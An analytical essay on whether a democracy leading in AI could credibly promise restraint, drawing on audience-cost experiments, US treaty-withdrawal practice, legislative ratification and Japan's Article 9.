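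Leeds's 2003 results are also less reassuring about a democracy that leads in AI than about democracies in general. Such a state would probably be a major power, and Leeds found that major powers broke their alliances more often. If its lead kept growing after it signed an agreement, its power would also have changed, which was another predictor of violation. The study's data end in 1944, so it does not show how these influences would combine in a state with a large technological lead.

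The evidence on changes of government probably applies better to AI agreements, since it concerns how democracies choose leaders and revise policy rather than their willingness to fight. But it covers only open decisions to end a treaty. If a government secretly built a forbidden system and left the treaty in place, the violation would not appear in the alliance data.

The work on treaty design may be more useful in practice, because a rival can read a draft before it has to trust anyone. The rival could propose a specific ban instead of a general pledge and see which clauses the leading state resists. If democracies write their commitments as carefully as Chiba and colleagues found, the state may well be resisting the clauses it thinks it might one day want to break, although it could also be doing so because it doubts that the rival would comply.

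## Would voters punish a leader who broke a promise of AI restraint?

Careful wording makes a breach easier to recognise, but somebody still has to punish the leader for it, and in a democracy that falls largely to voters. Political scientists have studied this kind of punishment, which they call audience costs, for three decades, but mostly in cases where leaders made threats. The difference matters because a leader breaks a promise of restraint by acting, which may benefit the country, whereas failing to carry out a threat usually gains it nothing.

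### How a threat becomes believable

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, asked how leaders in a crisis can learn whether their opponents mean to fight. Even a leader who doesn't intend to start a war can threaten one, so opponents have good reason to ignore the threat. But leaders make many of their threats in front of voters, and if voters punish leaders who back down, leaders have a reason not to bluff.

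Suppose a leader wants something from a neighbouring state. Getting it is worth 10, and quietly dropping the matter is worth 0. If the leader makes a public threat, there is a 40 per cent chance that the neighbour gives in. Otherwise the leader must fight or back down. A resolute leader values war at 2, and a bluffer values it at −12. If backing down after a threat is also worth 0, the bluffer expects 0.4 × 10 = 4 from making the threat. Both kinds of leader therefore make it, so the neighbour cannot use it to tell them apart.

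Now suppose that backing down costs the leader 10 in lost support. For the bluffer, a threat is worth 4 from the chance of success minus 0.6 × 10 = 6 from the chance of having to back down, a total of −2, so the bluffer doesn't make one. The resolute leader would fight rather than back down, so the penalty doesn't apply and the threat is still worth 5.2. Only resolute leaders now make threats, so the neighbour can believe them. In this example, a penalty above about 6.7 deters the bluffer. If the penalty exceeded 12, a bluffer who had already made a threat would rather fight an unwanted war than back down.

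The example treats the chance that the neighbour gives in as fixed, but a neighbour who believed every threat would give in more often, which would make bluffing tempting again. In Fearon's own model, both leaders can attack, back down or escalate at each moment, and the penalty for backing down grows the longer the public confrontation lasts. Fearon expected democracies to do especially well in such contests because their leaders answer to voters.

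### What survey experiments found

Historical cases can't easily show whether voters punish leaders who break their word, because leaders who expect punishment will avoid bluffing. Michael Tomz avoided this problem with a survey experiment in 2007. Respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the US president said that the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, the president threatened to send troops if the attack continued but then sent none. The United States sent no troops in either version, so any difference in approval came from the unfulfilled threat.

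The penalty Tomz found was 16 percentage points, according to *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015). When Tomz asked respondents why they disapproved, 72 per cent said it was because the president had said one thing and done another.

Later experiments suggest that presidents can avoid much of this penalty. In 2012 Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz added a version in which the president backed down after receiving new information. Approval was 39 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for a president who had stayed out from the start. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign of a penalty.

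It is also unclear what respondents were punishing. Unlike a president who stays out, one who makes an empty threat has both threatened war and failed to follow through. Kertzer and Brutger argue in *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016) that voters may punish a leader for each, and they call the penalty for threatening force a "belligerence cost". In *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019), Nomikos and Sambanis add that respondents may simply think the president incompetent for failing to get the result they wanted. In their results, perceived incompetence accounted for more of the lost approval than inconsistency and belligerence did.

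### The historians' objections

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched the history of crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any evidence of audience costs. Leaders rarely made threats clear enough to commit themselves, and they tended to be vague about when, where and how they would respond. They could then argue, for example, that the threat had never covered what the opponent did, or that they had carried it out in a milder way, such as by boycotting the opponent's Olympics.

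Snyder and Borghard also found that the public cared more about what a policy achieved than about whether it matched the leader's words. They found no case of a dovish public punishing a leader for failing to carry out a threat. In the few cases where audience costs seemed to matter, the public had wanted a hard line from the start, so it is hard to tell whether people were angry about the broken commitment or the soft policy.

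The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached similar conclusions in 2012 from his own study of great-power crises. He argued that opponents ignored democratic leaders' commitments even when those leaders tied their hands. In the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced a blockade on television, but Nikita Khrushchev seems to have given little thought to how retreat would hurt Kennedy at home. In the same year, Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser challenged the statistical evidence, showing that the datasets behind the supposed success of democratic threats contained few real threats of any kind. When they used data collected specifically on coercive threats, the democratic advantage disappeared.

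Defenders of the theory can fairly answer that historians should expect to find few punished bluffs, since leaders who fear punishment seldom bluff. In a reply to Trachtenberg, the political scientist Branislav Slantchev also objects that the theory does not specify which kinds of government can generate audience costs. These replies may be enough to defend the theory, but they do not help a rival judge whether a particular democracy's voters would punish a breach.

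Some newer evidence suggests that people on the receiving end of a threat expect a foreign leader to lose approval at home for backing down. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 Americans to imagine a foreign leader in a dispute over a US military base. Respondents expected the leader's own people to be 28.6 percentage points less approving if the leader had threatened to remove the base by force and then done nothing than if the leader had made no threat. They expected about the same penalty for a dictator as for an elected leader. This answers part of Trachtenberg's objection, although survey respondents may not think like leaders such as Khrushchev.

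### Breaking a promise by using force

If voters dislike inconsistency for its own sake, they should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. Levy and colleagues call this "backing in", and call failing to carry out a threat "backing out". In the summer of 2014 they tested both on 2,226 Americans in an online experiment using Tomz's scenario, in which one country invades its neighbour.

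| What the president said | What the president then did | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| The US would stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| The US would stay out | Sent troops | 41% |
| The US would stay out | Sent troops, citing new information | 51% |
| The US would send troops if the attack continued | Sent troops | 53% |
| The US would send troops if the attack continued | Stayed out | 29% |
| The US would send troops if the attack continued | Stayed out, citing new information | 65% |

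Levy and colleagues compare approval of presidents who took the same action after saying different things. Approval was 22 points lower for backing out and 12 points lower for backing in. But a president who has already promised restraint can only choose between keeping the promise, which got 51 per cent approval, and breaking it, which got 41 per cent. Breaking it while citing new information also got 51 per cent, so the excuse removed the entire penalty.

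In this experiment, "new information" meant intelligence that intervening was in America's interest, together with agreement among military experts. When a follow-up survey tested the two separately, each reduced the punishment, and intelligence reduced it slightly more. Presidents may not even need to cite new information. Among respondents who had read nothing about it, those told that the president intervened after promising to stay out were 8 percentage points more likely to assume there had been some than those told that the president stayed out after promising to intervene. Levy and colleagues suspect that many people also understood the promise to stay out as applying only "at this time".

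Even the 12-point penalty may not be reliable. Takei and Paolino repeated the experiment in the summer of 2021 (*Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, 2022) and again found a penalty for backing out, but respondents were no less supportive of a president who backed in than of one who had been consistent. A 2017 experiment by Kai Quek did find that people punish leaders for violating a commitment to peace. The penalty therefore seems to depend on the time and the circumstances, which makes it a poor guarantee for a rival.

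The scenario also differs from a breach of AI restraint in ways that could lead voters to punish the breach more or less harshly. The president in the scenario sends troops to help the victim of an invasion, which probably makes the broken promise easier to forgive than an unprovoked attack would be. But that president also made the promise, whereas a promise of AI restraint might have to last through several presidencies, and a successor could tell voters that they weren't bound by a promise they hadn't made.

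### A covert attack in the name of self-defence

Suppose a president publicly promises never to use AI for a first strike or to coerce another country. Two years later, the president secretly orders an AI system to break into and disable a rival's air-defence network. When rumours spread, the White House says that the rival was preparing to attack and that the United States acted in self-defence. Voters would punish the president at the polls only if they learned what happened, agreed that it broke the promise, and objected.

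The survey experiments told respondents about the breach, but real voters depend on other people to find out. Potter and Baum (2010) argue in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* that audience costs require a free press, because the public otherwise has no reliable way to learn how a leader's foreign policy has turned out. In *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, Slantchev (2006) models politicians and the media as sources of information. The leader and the opposition both have political reasons to distort the truth, and media reports are noisy and may be biased.

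Voters would have trouble learning about this operation from either source. Secrecy law could keep officials and briefed legislators from talking, and reporters might not be able to tell an attack from a software failure. The rival would know that its radars had stopped working, but might keep quiet to avoid revealing its weakness. If it did complain, American voters would have to take a hostile government's word over their own president's to believe it. The operation could still leak, especially if many people worked on it, but perhaps only after the next election.

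If the story does come out, voters have to decide whether the president broke the promise. The White House could argue that disabling a radar is not a "strike", or that a promise not to strike first never ruled out self-defence. Abraham Lincoln left himself similar room for interpretation in 1861. Levy and colleagues describe how he promised not to invade the Southern states and, even after the attack on Fort Sumter, wrote that he had no purpose to invade Virginia, "as I understand the word invasion". By the end of June he was meeting his generals to authorise an offensive there.

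A president who claims self-defence is also appealing to new information, the excuse that removed the whole penalty in the 2014 experiment. The president would control the intelligence and could decline to publish it. A more specific promise would help somewhat. Levy and colleagues suggest that voters may find it easier to catch a leader who backs out of a threat, because a threat specifies what will trigger it, whereas the promise to stay out in their experiment had no stated conditions. If the promise listed disabling another country's air defences as a breach, there would be less to argue about, though the president could still claim that an attack had been imminent.

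Finally, voters might agree that the president broke the promise and still approve. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to gain. The research on threats gives this doubt some support. If much of the measured penalty reflects perceived incompetence, a president who disabled a rival's defences without losing any soldiers might look very competent. The 2014 experiment did not directly test any of this, as it left out whether the intervention succeeded and how many people died.

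An unprovoked attack could still anger both voters who care about the country's word and voters who dislike the use of force. In the 2014 experiment, a major reason people disapproved of a president who backed in was their worry that other countries would no longer believe American promises. Fear of retaliation might matter more than either concern. If the rival responded by shutting down American power stations, the president could be in serious trouble. But voters would then be punishing the president for an attack that failed to prevent retaliation, and a rival has most reason to fear an attack that leaves it unable to retaliate.

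Together, these doubts can greatly reduce the expected penalty from voters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50 per cent chance that voters find out, a 40 per cent chance that they then agree the promise was broken, and a 50 per cent chance that they then hold it against the president. The expected penalty is a tenth of what it would be if all three were certain. In the earlier example of blocking and punishment, institutions had an even chance of stopping a breach, and an expected penalty of 10 protected the promise until the leader's gain reached 20. If that whole penalty came from voters and fell by the same proportion, to 1, the promise would hold only until the gain reached 2. The three chances also affect one another, since a successful operation gives the president more credibility when he explains it.

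### Punishment by foreign audiences

Other countries may punish a breach even if voters at home do not, chiefly by refusing to believe the next promise. In a May 2024 experiment on this, 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Some also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. The build-up was the same in both versions, so the comparison isolates the effect of the broken commitment.

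Learning about the earlier commitment reduced the share of respondents who would believe China's future commitments by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, the share fell by 5 points, which could be due to chance. On a four-point scale of belief, the drop was 0.40 for China and 0.16 for Japan, and both drops are unlikely to be due to chance. But respondents' willingness to work with either government did not clearly change.

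This pattern is a problem for a rival that hopes other countries will help enforce a promise of AI restraint. The rival would surely stop trusting a leading state that broke its promise, but that prospect deters the leading state only while it still needs something from the rival. The leading state's allies probably have more to withhold, such as military bases, intelligence and parts for AI chips. If they respond as Americans did to Japan, they will be slow to condemn a friend, and some might be relieved to see a common enemy's defences fail. They would have a stronger reason to object if the same AI system could disable their own defences, or if they expected the rival to retaliate against bases on their soil.

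## Does ratification by a legislature stop a government from leaving an agreement?

Treaties commonly include a clause that lets any party leave after giving notice. A state that uses such a clause acts lawfully, so voters and allies may see no breach to punish. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, calls these clauses pervasive and notes that scholars had largely ignored them. If a leading state ratified a treaty on AI restraint, its rivals would want to know whether the legislature that approved the treaty could also keep the government in it. For about a century, American presidents have mostly left treaties without seeking the legislature's approval.

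### Two-thirds to join, one president to leave

Under Article II of the US Constitution, the president can make a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present agree. The text does not mention leaving one. *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes how practice developed. In 1798, when war with France seemed likely, Congress ended four treaties with France by statute. For most of the next century, Congress or the Senate authorised an exit in advance or approved it afterwards. When Congress called for an end to the treaty with Britain over the Oregon Territory, Secretary of State James Buchanan told the American envoy in London that the president had a duty to comply. President McKinley's administration broke with this practice in 1899 by ending parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland on its own. In 1909 an executive memorandum still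 described joint action with Congress as the more "effective and unquestionable" method, but presidents acting alone ended treaties more often under Franklin Roosevelt, and this later became the norm.

Bradley (2014), in *Treaty Termination and Historical Gloss*, attributes this change to a long build-up of presidential claims and actions that Congress did not resist, until most lawyers accepted that presidents could terminate treaties alone. It happened without a court order or a constitutional amendment, so a foreign government that relied on the nineteenth-century understanding would have lost its protection without any single event to warn it.

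Only one case on the question has reached the US Supreme Court. President Carter had announced that he would end the defence treaty with Taiwan to recognise the government in Beijing, and Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A district judge ruled that Carter needed the legislature's approval, and an appeals court ruled that he did not. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who was right. Four justices thought that treaty exit was a political question, meaning one that judges should leave to Congress and the president. Justice Lewis Powell cast the fifth vote for dismissal on the narrower ground that Congress had taken no formal step against the exit. If it had, he wrote, the Court would have had a duty to decide. The treaty ended. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, presidents have since terminated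 dozens of others on their own, usually without controversy.

Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, thinks this practice has no sound basis. In *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* (2018), he argues that *Goldwater* did not settle who holds the power and that a court could now rule on the question. His "mirror principle" would require about as much legislative approval to leave an agreement as to join it. Nevitt and Patel (2026) explain in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* that, for a treaty, this would mean approval by two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress.

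Koh's side compares treaties to statutes, which no president can repeal, while defenders of presidential power compare them to senior officials, whom the Senate must confirm but the president can often dismiss alone. Murphy and Swaine (2024), in *Presidential Power to Exit Treaties*, sympathise with Koh's aim but think the mirror principle works better as an aspiration than as an enforceable rule. This argument matters less to a rival government than whether anyone can stop a withdrawal notice once the president has sent it. Under international law, a head of state can generally withdraw by following the treaty's own terms, so other governments would probably treat the United States as having left even before the domestic legal dispute was settled.

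Many American promises never reach the Senate as treaties. In a congressional-executive agreement, both houses approve a deal by ordinary majorities, as they did with the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). A president can also conclude some executive agreements without any vote, or make a political commitment, which is not legally binding. Bradley (2018), in *Congressional-Executive Agreements*, reports that some commentators who accept that a president, acting alone, can leave a treaty reject this for deals that Congress approved. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding, disagreed in the case of NAFTA in 2018. According to Lawfare's *OLC Releases Opinions on the President's Obligations Related to NAFTA*, it advised that the president could leave without further legislation, noting that Congress had set no limit on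 leaving when it approved the agreement.

### American exits since 2001

| Agreement | How the United States joined | Notice of exit | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Treaty with Senate consent | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Political commitment | None | 8 May 2018 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | Treaty with Senate consent | 2 February 2019 | 2 August 2019 |
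| Treaty on Open Skies | Treaty with Senate consent | 22 May 2020 | 22 November 2020 |
| Paris Agreement, first exit | Executive agreement | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020; rejoined 19 February 2021 |
| World Health Organization, first attempt | Joint resolution of Congress | 6 July 2020 | Never; cancelled in January 2021 |
| World Health Organization, second attempt | As above | 22 January 2025 | 22 January 2026 |
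| Paris Agreement, second exit | Executive agreement | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
| UN climate convention | Treaty with Senate consent | 27 February 2026 | Due 27 February 2027 |

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty is probably the closest precedent for a limit on AI, because it restricted a military technology that the United States later wanted to build. The 1972 treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against missiles, which left each exposed to the other's retaliation. President George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty so that the United States could build defences against smaller states such as North Korea. Government lawyers had advised in a November 2001 opinion, which the Justice Department published in 2009, that the president could suspend the relevant articles on his own authority. Few members of Congress objected. Representative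 Dennis Kucinich sued, but a district court dismissed the case as a political question. Russia, much weaker than the Soviet Union had been, called the withdrawal a mistake. A day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia abandoned START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads.

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 had less legal protection. President Obama treated it as a political commitment, and President Trump ended American participation in a speech, complaining that the deal's limits would expire and did not cover Iran's missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (2018) points out that a UN Security Council resolution had made at least some of the deal's terms binding in international law. Under US law, however, the president and Congress could restore sanctions even if doing so broke international law. Congress had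 passed a law in 2015 that let it review the deal, but this did not stop the withdrawal. Britain, France and Germany regretted the decision and stayed in, and a year later Iran began to exceed the deal's limits on its nuclear programme.

The American exit from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles, caused less trouble with allies. The United States accused Russia of deploying a forbidden missile, and NATO supported the decision to leave. Democrats in Congress criticised the decision but did not block it, and Russia suspended its own participation. A rival that complied with an AI agreement might find this case less worrying than the ABM exit, although the leading state would judge that compliance for itself.

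Congress tried harder to protect the Treaty on Open Skies, which let 34 states fly unarmed observation planes over one another's territory. A 2019 statute required the administration to notify Congress at least 120 days before it gave the other members notice. The administration also had to confirm that leaving was in the national interest and that it had consulted the other members. It gave them notice without waiting the 120 days. The Office of Legal Counsel (2020) argued in *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* that the waiting period was unconstitutional because it interfered with the president's exclusive power to carry out treaties and conduct diplomacy. The Congressional Research Service believes this was the first time the executive branch had publicly claimed that Congress cannot restrict treaty exits by statute.

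If the administration had notified Congress on 22 May and waited those four months, it could have given the other members notice on 19 September at the earliest. The treaty's own six-month period would then have run until March 2021, two months into the next presidential term. *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* (2020) points out that by ignoring the statute, the administration ensured that the exit was complete before that term began.

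American officials justified leaving the Open Skies Treaty by citing Russian violations, including limits on flights over the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. Twelve European governments shared these concerns but regretted the withdrawal and remained committed to the treaty. Members of both parties in Congress opposed the decision (Reif and Bugos, 2020, *U.S. to Withdraw From Open Skies Treaty*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee condemned it as illegal, but the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee supported it, and Congress took no formal action afterwards. The law professor David Koplow wrote in a guest post on the blog of the arms control analyst Krepon (2020, *U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty*) that the Supreme Court would have had to resolve the conflict if either house had pursued it in court. Russia announced its own withdrawal in January 2021, and that May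 the Biden administration decided not to rejoin.

The Paris Agreement on climate change shows how easily presidents can reverse one another when the Senate has never voted on an agreement. Trump withdrew the United States, Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his own first day back. He could leave without Congress, but he could not shorten the year's notice that the agreement requires. His order referred to an immediate effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the Paris Agreement*, but the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), the official notification to other members, dated the exit a year later.

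Congress approved US membership of the World Health Organization in 1948, but it did not prevent either of Trump's attempts to leave. The one-year notice period allowed Biden to cancel the first withdrawal with months still to run. Trump gave the second notice at the start of a presidential term, so he was still in office when the year ended.

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States out of 66 international bodies, 31 of them UN bodies, which the White House described as contrary to American interests (*President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations*, 2026). They included the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved by 92 votes to 0 in 1992 (Inside Climate News, *As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties, Legal Scholars Debate*). No other country has announced that it will leave the convention (Carbon Brief, *What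 Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*).

The administration did not notify the UN until 27 February, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). Congress therefore had seven weeks to pass a law against the exit but did not. The UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, warned in UN Climate Change's *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026) that leaving would harm American jobs and living standards. In November 2026 an 18-member House delegation pressed for renewed cooperation at the UN climate talks in Türkiye. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reported that the visit did not change the country's status.

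A future president may be able to rejoin the convention without another Senate vote. Nevitt and Patel adopt the law professor Jean Galbraith's argument that the Senate's original consent remains valid after the country leaves. Rejoining would then be easier, but Senate-approved treaties would become more like the Paris Agreement, because the country could leave and rejoin as presidents change. Rejoining an AI treaty would not undo what the leading state had built while outside it.

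A treaty can also end without anybody leaving. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The two governments extended it in 2021, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to respect the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two governments made no formal agreement. President Trump called for a better treaty instead, and Russia declared that neither side had any remaining obligations. The Senate had consented in 2010 to a treaty with an end date, so nobody needed its approval to let the limits lapse.

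### The statute on leaving NATO

Congress has protected the North Atlantic Treaty more strongly than any other treaty. A 2023 law, codified in the U.S. Code title *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, forbids the president to suspend, end or leave the treaty without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. It bars the use of federal money for an unapproved exit and requires the president to notify two committees at least 180 days in advance. The Congressional Research Service thinks it is the first statute to prohibit a president from leaving a treaty unilaterally. In effect, the law applies Koh's mirror principle to this one agreement.

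Nobody has tested the statute. The government has not withdrawn the 2020 legal opinion, so a president could call the statute unconstitutional and give notice of withdrawal anyway. Judges would find it harder than in 1979 to dismiss the case as a political question, because Congress has now taken the formal step that Justice Powell found missing. In 2012 the Supreme Court also agreed to decide whether a statute on passports wrongly limited the president's foreign policy powers.

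Finding somebody entitled to sue may be harder. American courts require plaintiffs to show an injury of their own, and they usually treat an exit without Congress's approval as an injury to Congress rather than to individual members. An early version of the NATO law would have let either house authorise a lawsuit, but Congress dropped that clause from the final text. A Congress that approved an AI treaty could pass a similar statute alongside it and include the clause.

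In April 2026, after NATO members had not helped to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, Trump said he was "absolutely" considering leaving the alliance, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026). By October, officials were saying they had no plans to focus on leaving, Raufoglu (2026) reports in *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push 'NATO Shield' Bill*. One Democrat and one Republican had introduced the NATO Shield bill in the House in September. It would end any action to leave after 30 days unless Congress approved it, and would speed up court review.

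The existing statute may have helped deter Trump from leaving the treaty, or he may have had other reasons to stay. Even if the statute keeps the United States in the treaty, it does not determine how many troops the country stations in Europe or how it responds to an attack.

### Where governments had to ask parliament

Courts elsewhere have required governments to get the legislature's approval before leaving an agreement. After British voters chose in 2016 to leave the European Union, the government planned to give notice of withdrawal on its own authority. In *Miller*, decided in January 2017, the UK Supreme Court ruled by eight to three that ministers needed an act of Parliament, because EU membership had given people in Britain legal rights that ministers could not remove on their own. A month later, a South African high court struck down the government's notice of withdrawal from the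 International Criminal Court. South Africa's parliament had approved joining, and the court held that the government also needed parliament's approval to leave.

Britain's Parliament passed the necessary act within two months of *Miller*, and the government gave notice to leave the EU on 29 March 2017. South Africa's government responded to its ruling by revoking its notice and staying in the International Criminal Court. The South African reasoning would be more useful to a foreign state that wanted to preserve an AI treaty, because *Miller* depended on how leaving would affect domestic law and rights, and a promise not to attack other countries might not give anyone at home rights to lose.

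Parliaments may also want to leave. The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel landmines. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. Their parliaments had a real say in the decision, and all five approved, by 157 to 18 in Finland and 413 to 15 in Poland. The Baltic exits took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. Requiring the legislature's consent can stop a government from leaving on its own, but it does little when both fear the same enemy. A close race to build advanced AI could easily produce that kind of fear.

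### What a notice period is worth

Withdrawals are fairly common. Couveinhes Matsumoto (2022), in *La dénonciation des traités*, cites Helfer's count of 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, or about 26 a year across all countries. In *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict*, Helfer adds that the executive usually carries out the decision to withdraw alone. The count does not give the chance that a particular state will leave a particular treaty, and it treats leaving an obsolete technical convention the same as leaving the UN climate convention. Couveinhes Matsumoto also warns that a purely formal approach makes recent exits look like earlier ones and misses the policy behind them.

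When a state can leave lawfully, the notice period may be the main protection its partners have. It gives them time to prepare and gives the departing state time to change its mind, as the United States did after its first attempt to leave the WHO. After leaving the ABM Treaty, the United States did not place its first new long-range interceptors in Alaska until 2004, which also gave Russia time to adjust. AI could advance much faster. If, for illustration, the leading state's advantage doubled every four months, it would be nearly three times as large at the end of a six-month notice period and eight times as large after a year.

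If a treaty limits only how states use AI, the leading state can keep building it during the notice period for withdrawal. A longer notice period then gives the rival more time to prepare, but may leave it further behind when the promise ends. A treaty that limits what states build could protect the rival better if the notice period were longer than the time needed to build a forbidden system, and if inspectors stayed until the end. Even then, a notice of withdrawal could tempt a weaker rival into preventive war, because the rival would know when the promise would end.

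Under the Ottawa Convention, if a state is at war when its notice period ends, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war is over. Ukraine was already fighting Russia and could not leave as its neighbours did, so in July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the convention, although the text makes no provision for suspension. An AI treaty could similarly prevent withdrawals from taking effect during a crisis, but a government that felt sufficiently threatened might ignore the rule.

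A legislature could give a rival some protection after a treaty ends by putting the same limits into an ordinary statute. Helfer notes that leaving a treaty sometimes ends a state's obligations under international law but not under domestic law, or the reverse. The Congressional Research Service explains, for example, that leaving NATO would not automatically repeal the many American laws that refer to it. Similarly, a president who left an AI treaty would still need Congress to repeal the statutory limits.

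## How well did Japan's constitution limit its military?

Constitutional limits are usually the hardest for a government to undo, and Japan provides the longest test of such a limit on military force. Japan has not amended its constitution since it took effect in 1947, but the country now has large, modern armed forces and may lawfully use them to help defend an ally.

In Article 9 the Japanese people renounce war "as a sovereign right of the nation", along with the threat or use of force to settle international disputes. They also promise never to maintain land, sea or air forces or any other "war potential".

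Japan did not freely choose this limit, which American occupation officials drafted in 1946 on General Douglas MacArthur's instructions. *Waging War* (Haley, 2005) describes how the wording became looser before it took effect. MacArthur's side wanted Japan to give up war even for its own security, but Charles Kades, the official who wrote the draft, thought that unrealistic and cut the phrase. A committee of the Diet, Japan's parliament, then linked the ban on armed forces to the aim of the article's first paragraph. Its chairman later said he had wanted to make clear that Japan could defend itself. Kades told Haley that he had not written a right of self-defence into the text because he feared how Americans would react, since Japan had called its attack on Pearl Harbor self-defence.

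As late as March 1952, Prime Minister Shigeru Yoshida conceded that Article 9 prohibited even defensive forces. But Japan already had a National Police Reserve, which MacArthur had ordered it to set up during the Korean War. In 1954, seven years after the constitution took effect, the government created the Ground, Maritime and Air Self-Defense Forces. It reasoned that the minimum force needed for self-defence was not the "war potential" that Article 9 bans. A neighbour that relied on a literal reading of the text would therefore have been wrong about Japan's military.

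### Courts that avoided the question

The Supreme Court has the final say on what Japan's constitution means, but it has given only one major ruling on Article 9. Protesters had entered an American air base near Tokyo, and a district court acquitted them because it considered the American forces in Japan to be forbidden war potential. The Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment upon case of the so-called "SUNAKAWA CASE"* (1959) reversed the acquittals. It held that Japan kept its right of self-defence and that foreign troops were not Japan's own war potential. It also held that judges should leave the constitutionality of a treaty so important to the nation's survival to the cabinet, the Diet and ultimately the people, unless the treaty was obviously unconstitutional. The Court did not decide whether Japan could have forces of its own.

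American telegrams from 1959 raise doubts about the Court's independence. According to The Japan Times, the US ambassador urged Japan's foreign minister to appeal directly to the Supreme Court, and the chief justice told the ambassador privately that the case would get priority. The United States had a channel to the judges, but it was an ally that wanted the limit on Japan's military interpreted loosely.

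Haley counts about 25 cases on Article 9 between 1951 and 2001, seven of which reached the Supreme Court. Judges usually avoided the constitutional question. For example, when two brothers cut telephone lines at a military training ground, a court dismissed the charges because telephone wires were not military equipment under the relevant law. In 1973 a district judge did rule that the Self-Defense Forces were unconstitutional, in a case about a missile site in a protected forest, but the military had already finished building the site. A higher court reversed the ruling, and in 1982 the Supreme Court held that the villagers who had brought the case could no longer sue because the government had taken steps to protect their watershed.

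### The officials who kept the limit

With the Supreme Court silent, the Cabinet Legislation Bureau became the main interpreter of Article 9. This office of about 75 to 80 people checks government bills and advises ministers on the law. Fukuda and Liff, in *A Fourth Model of Constitutional Review?*, point out that the constitution does not mention the bureau and that its opinions are not legally binding. Most of its senior officials are on loan from ministries and not qualified lawyers. The bureau's authority comes largely from following precedent, and ministries rarely send it drafts that depend on a new reading of the constitution. Since 1952 the courts have struck down only one statute that the bureau had reviewed.

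Samuels observes in *The Future of Article 9* that politicians long found it useful to let these officials interpret the article. One likely benefit was that a prime minister who did not want to send troops abroad could tell Washington that the constitution forbade it.

Determined leaders could still change the bureau's position. The National Interest's *Japan's Article 9 Challenge* recounts how Yoshida and a later prime minister, Nobusuke Kishi, pressed the bureau into accepting the Self-Defense Forces and then nuclear weapons as constitutional. Japan's rejection of nuclear weapons therefore rests on policy rather than the constitution. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato's cabinet proposed in 1967 that Japan should not possess or produce nuclear weapons or allow them into the country, and the Diet endorsed these Three Non-Nuclear Principles in 1971.

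### Seventy years of loosening

| Year | Change | How the government made it |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Self-Defense Forces created | Statute and a new reading of Article 9 |
| 1972 | Ban on fighting for allies restated and explained | Government statement to the Diet |
| 1976 | Military spending capped at 1% of national product | Cabinet decision, dropped in 1987 |
| 1992 | Troops may join UN peacekeeping | Statute |
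| 2001–2003 | Non-combat missions in the Indian Ocean and Iraq | Special statutes |
| 2014 | Force allowed for an ally under three conditions | Cabinet decision |
| 2015 | New powers written into law | Statutes |
| 2022 | Missiles for striking enemy territory; spending to reach 2% | Cabinet decision |
| 2026 | Exports of lethal weapons allowed in principle | Cabinet decision |

The 1972 statement concerned collective self-defence, which means using force to help another country that is under attack. The government accepted that Japan had this right under international law but held that the constitution forbade Japan to exercise it. Japan could use force only if it was attacked and had no other way to stop the attack, and even then it could use only the minimum force necessary.

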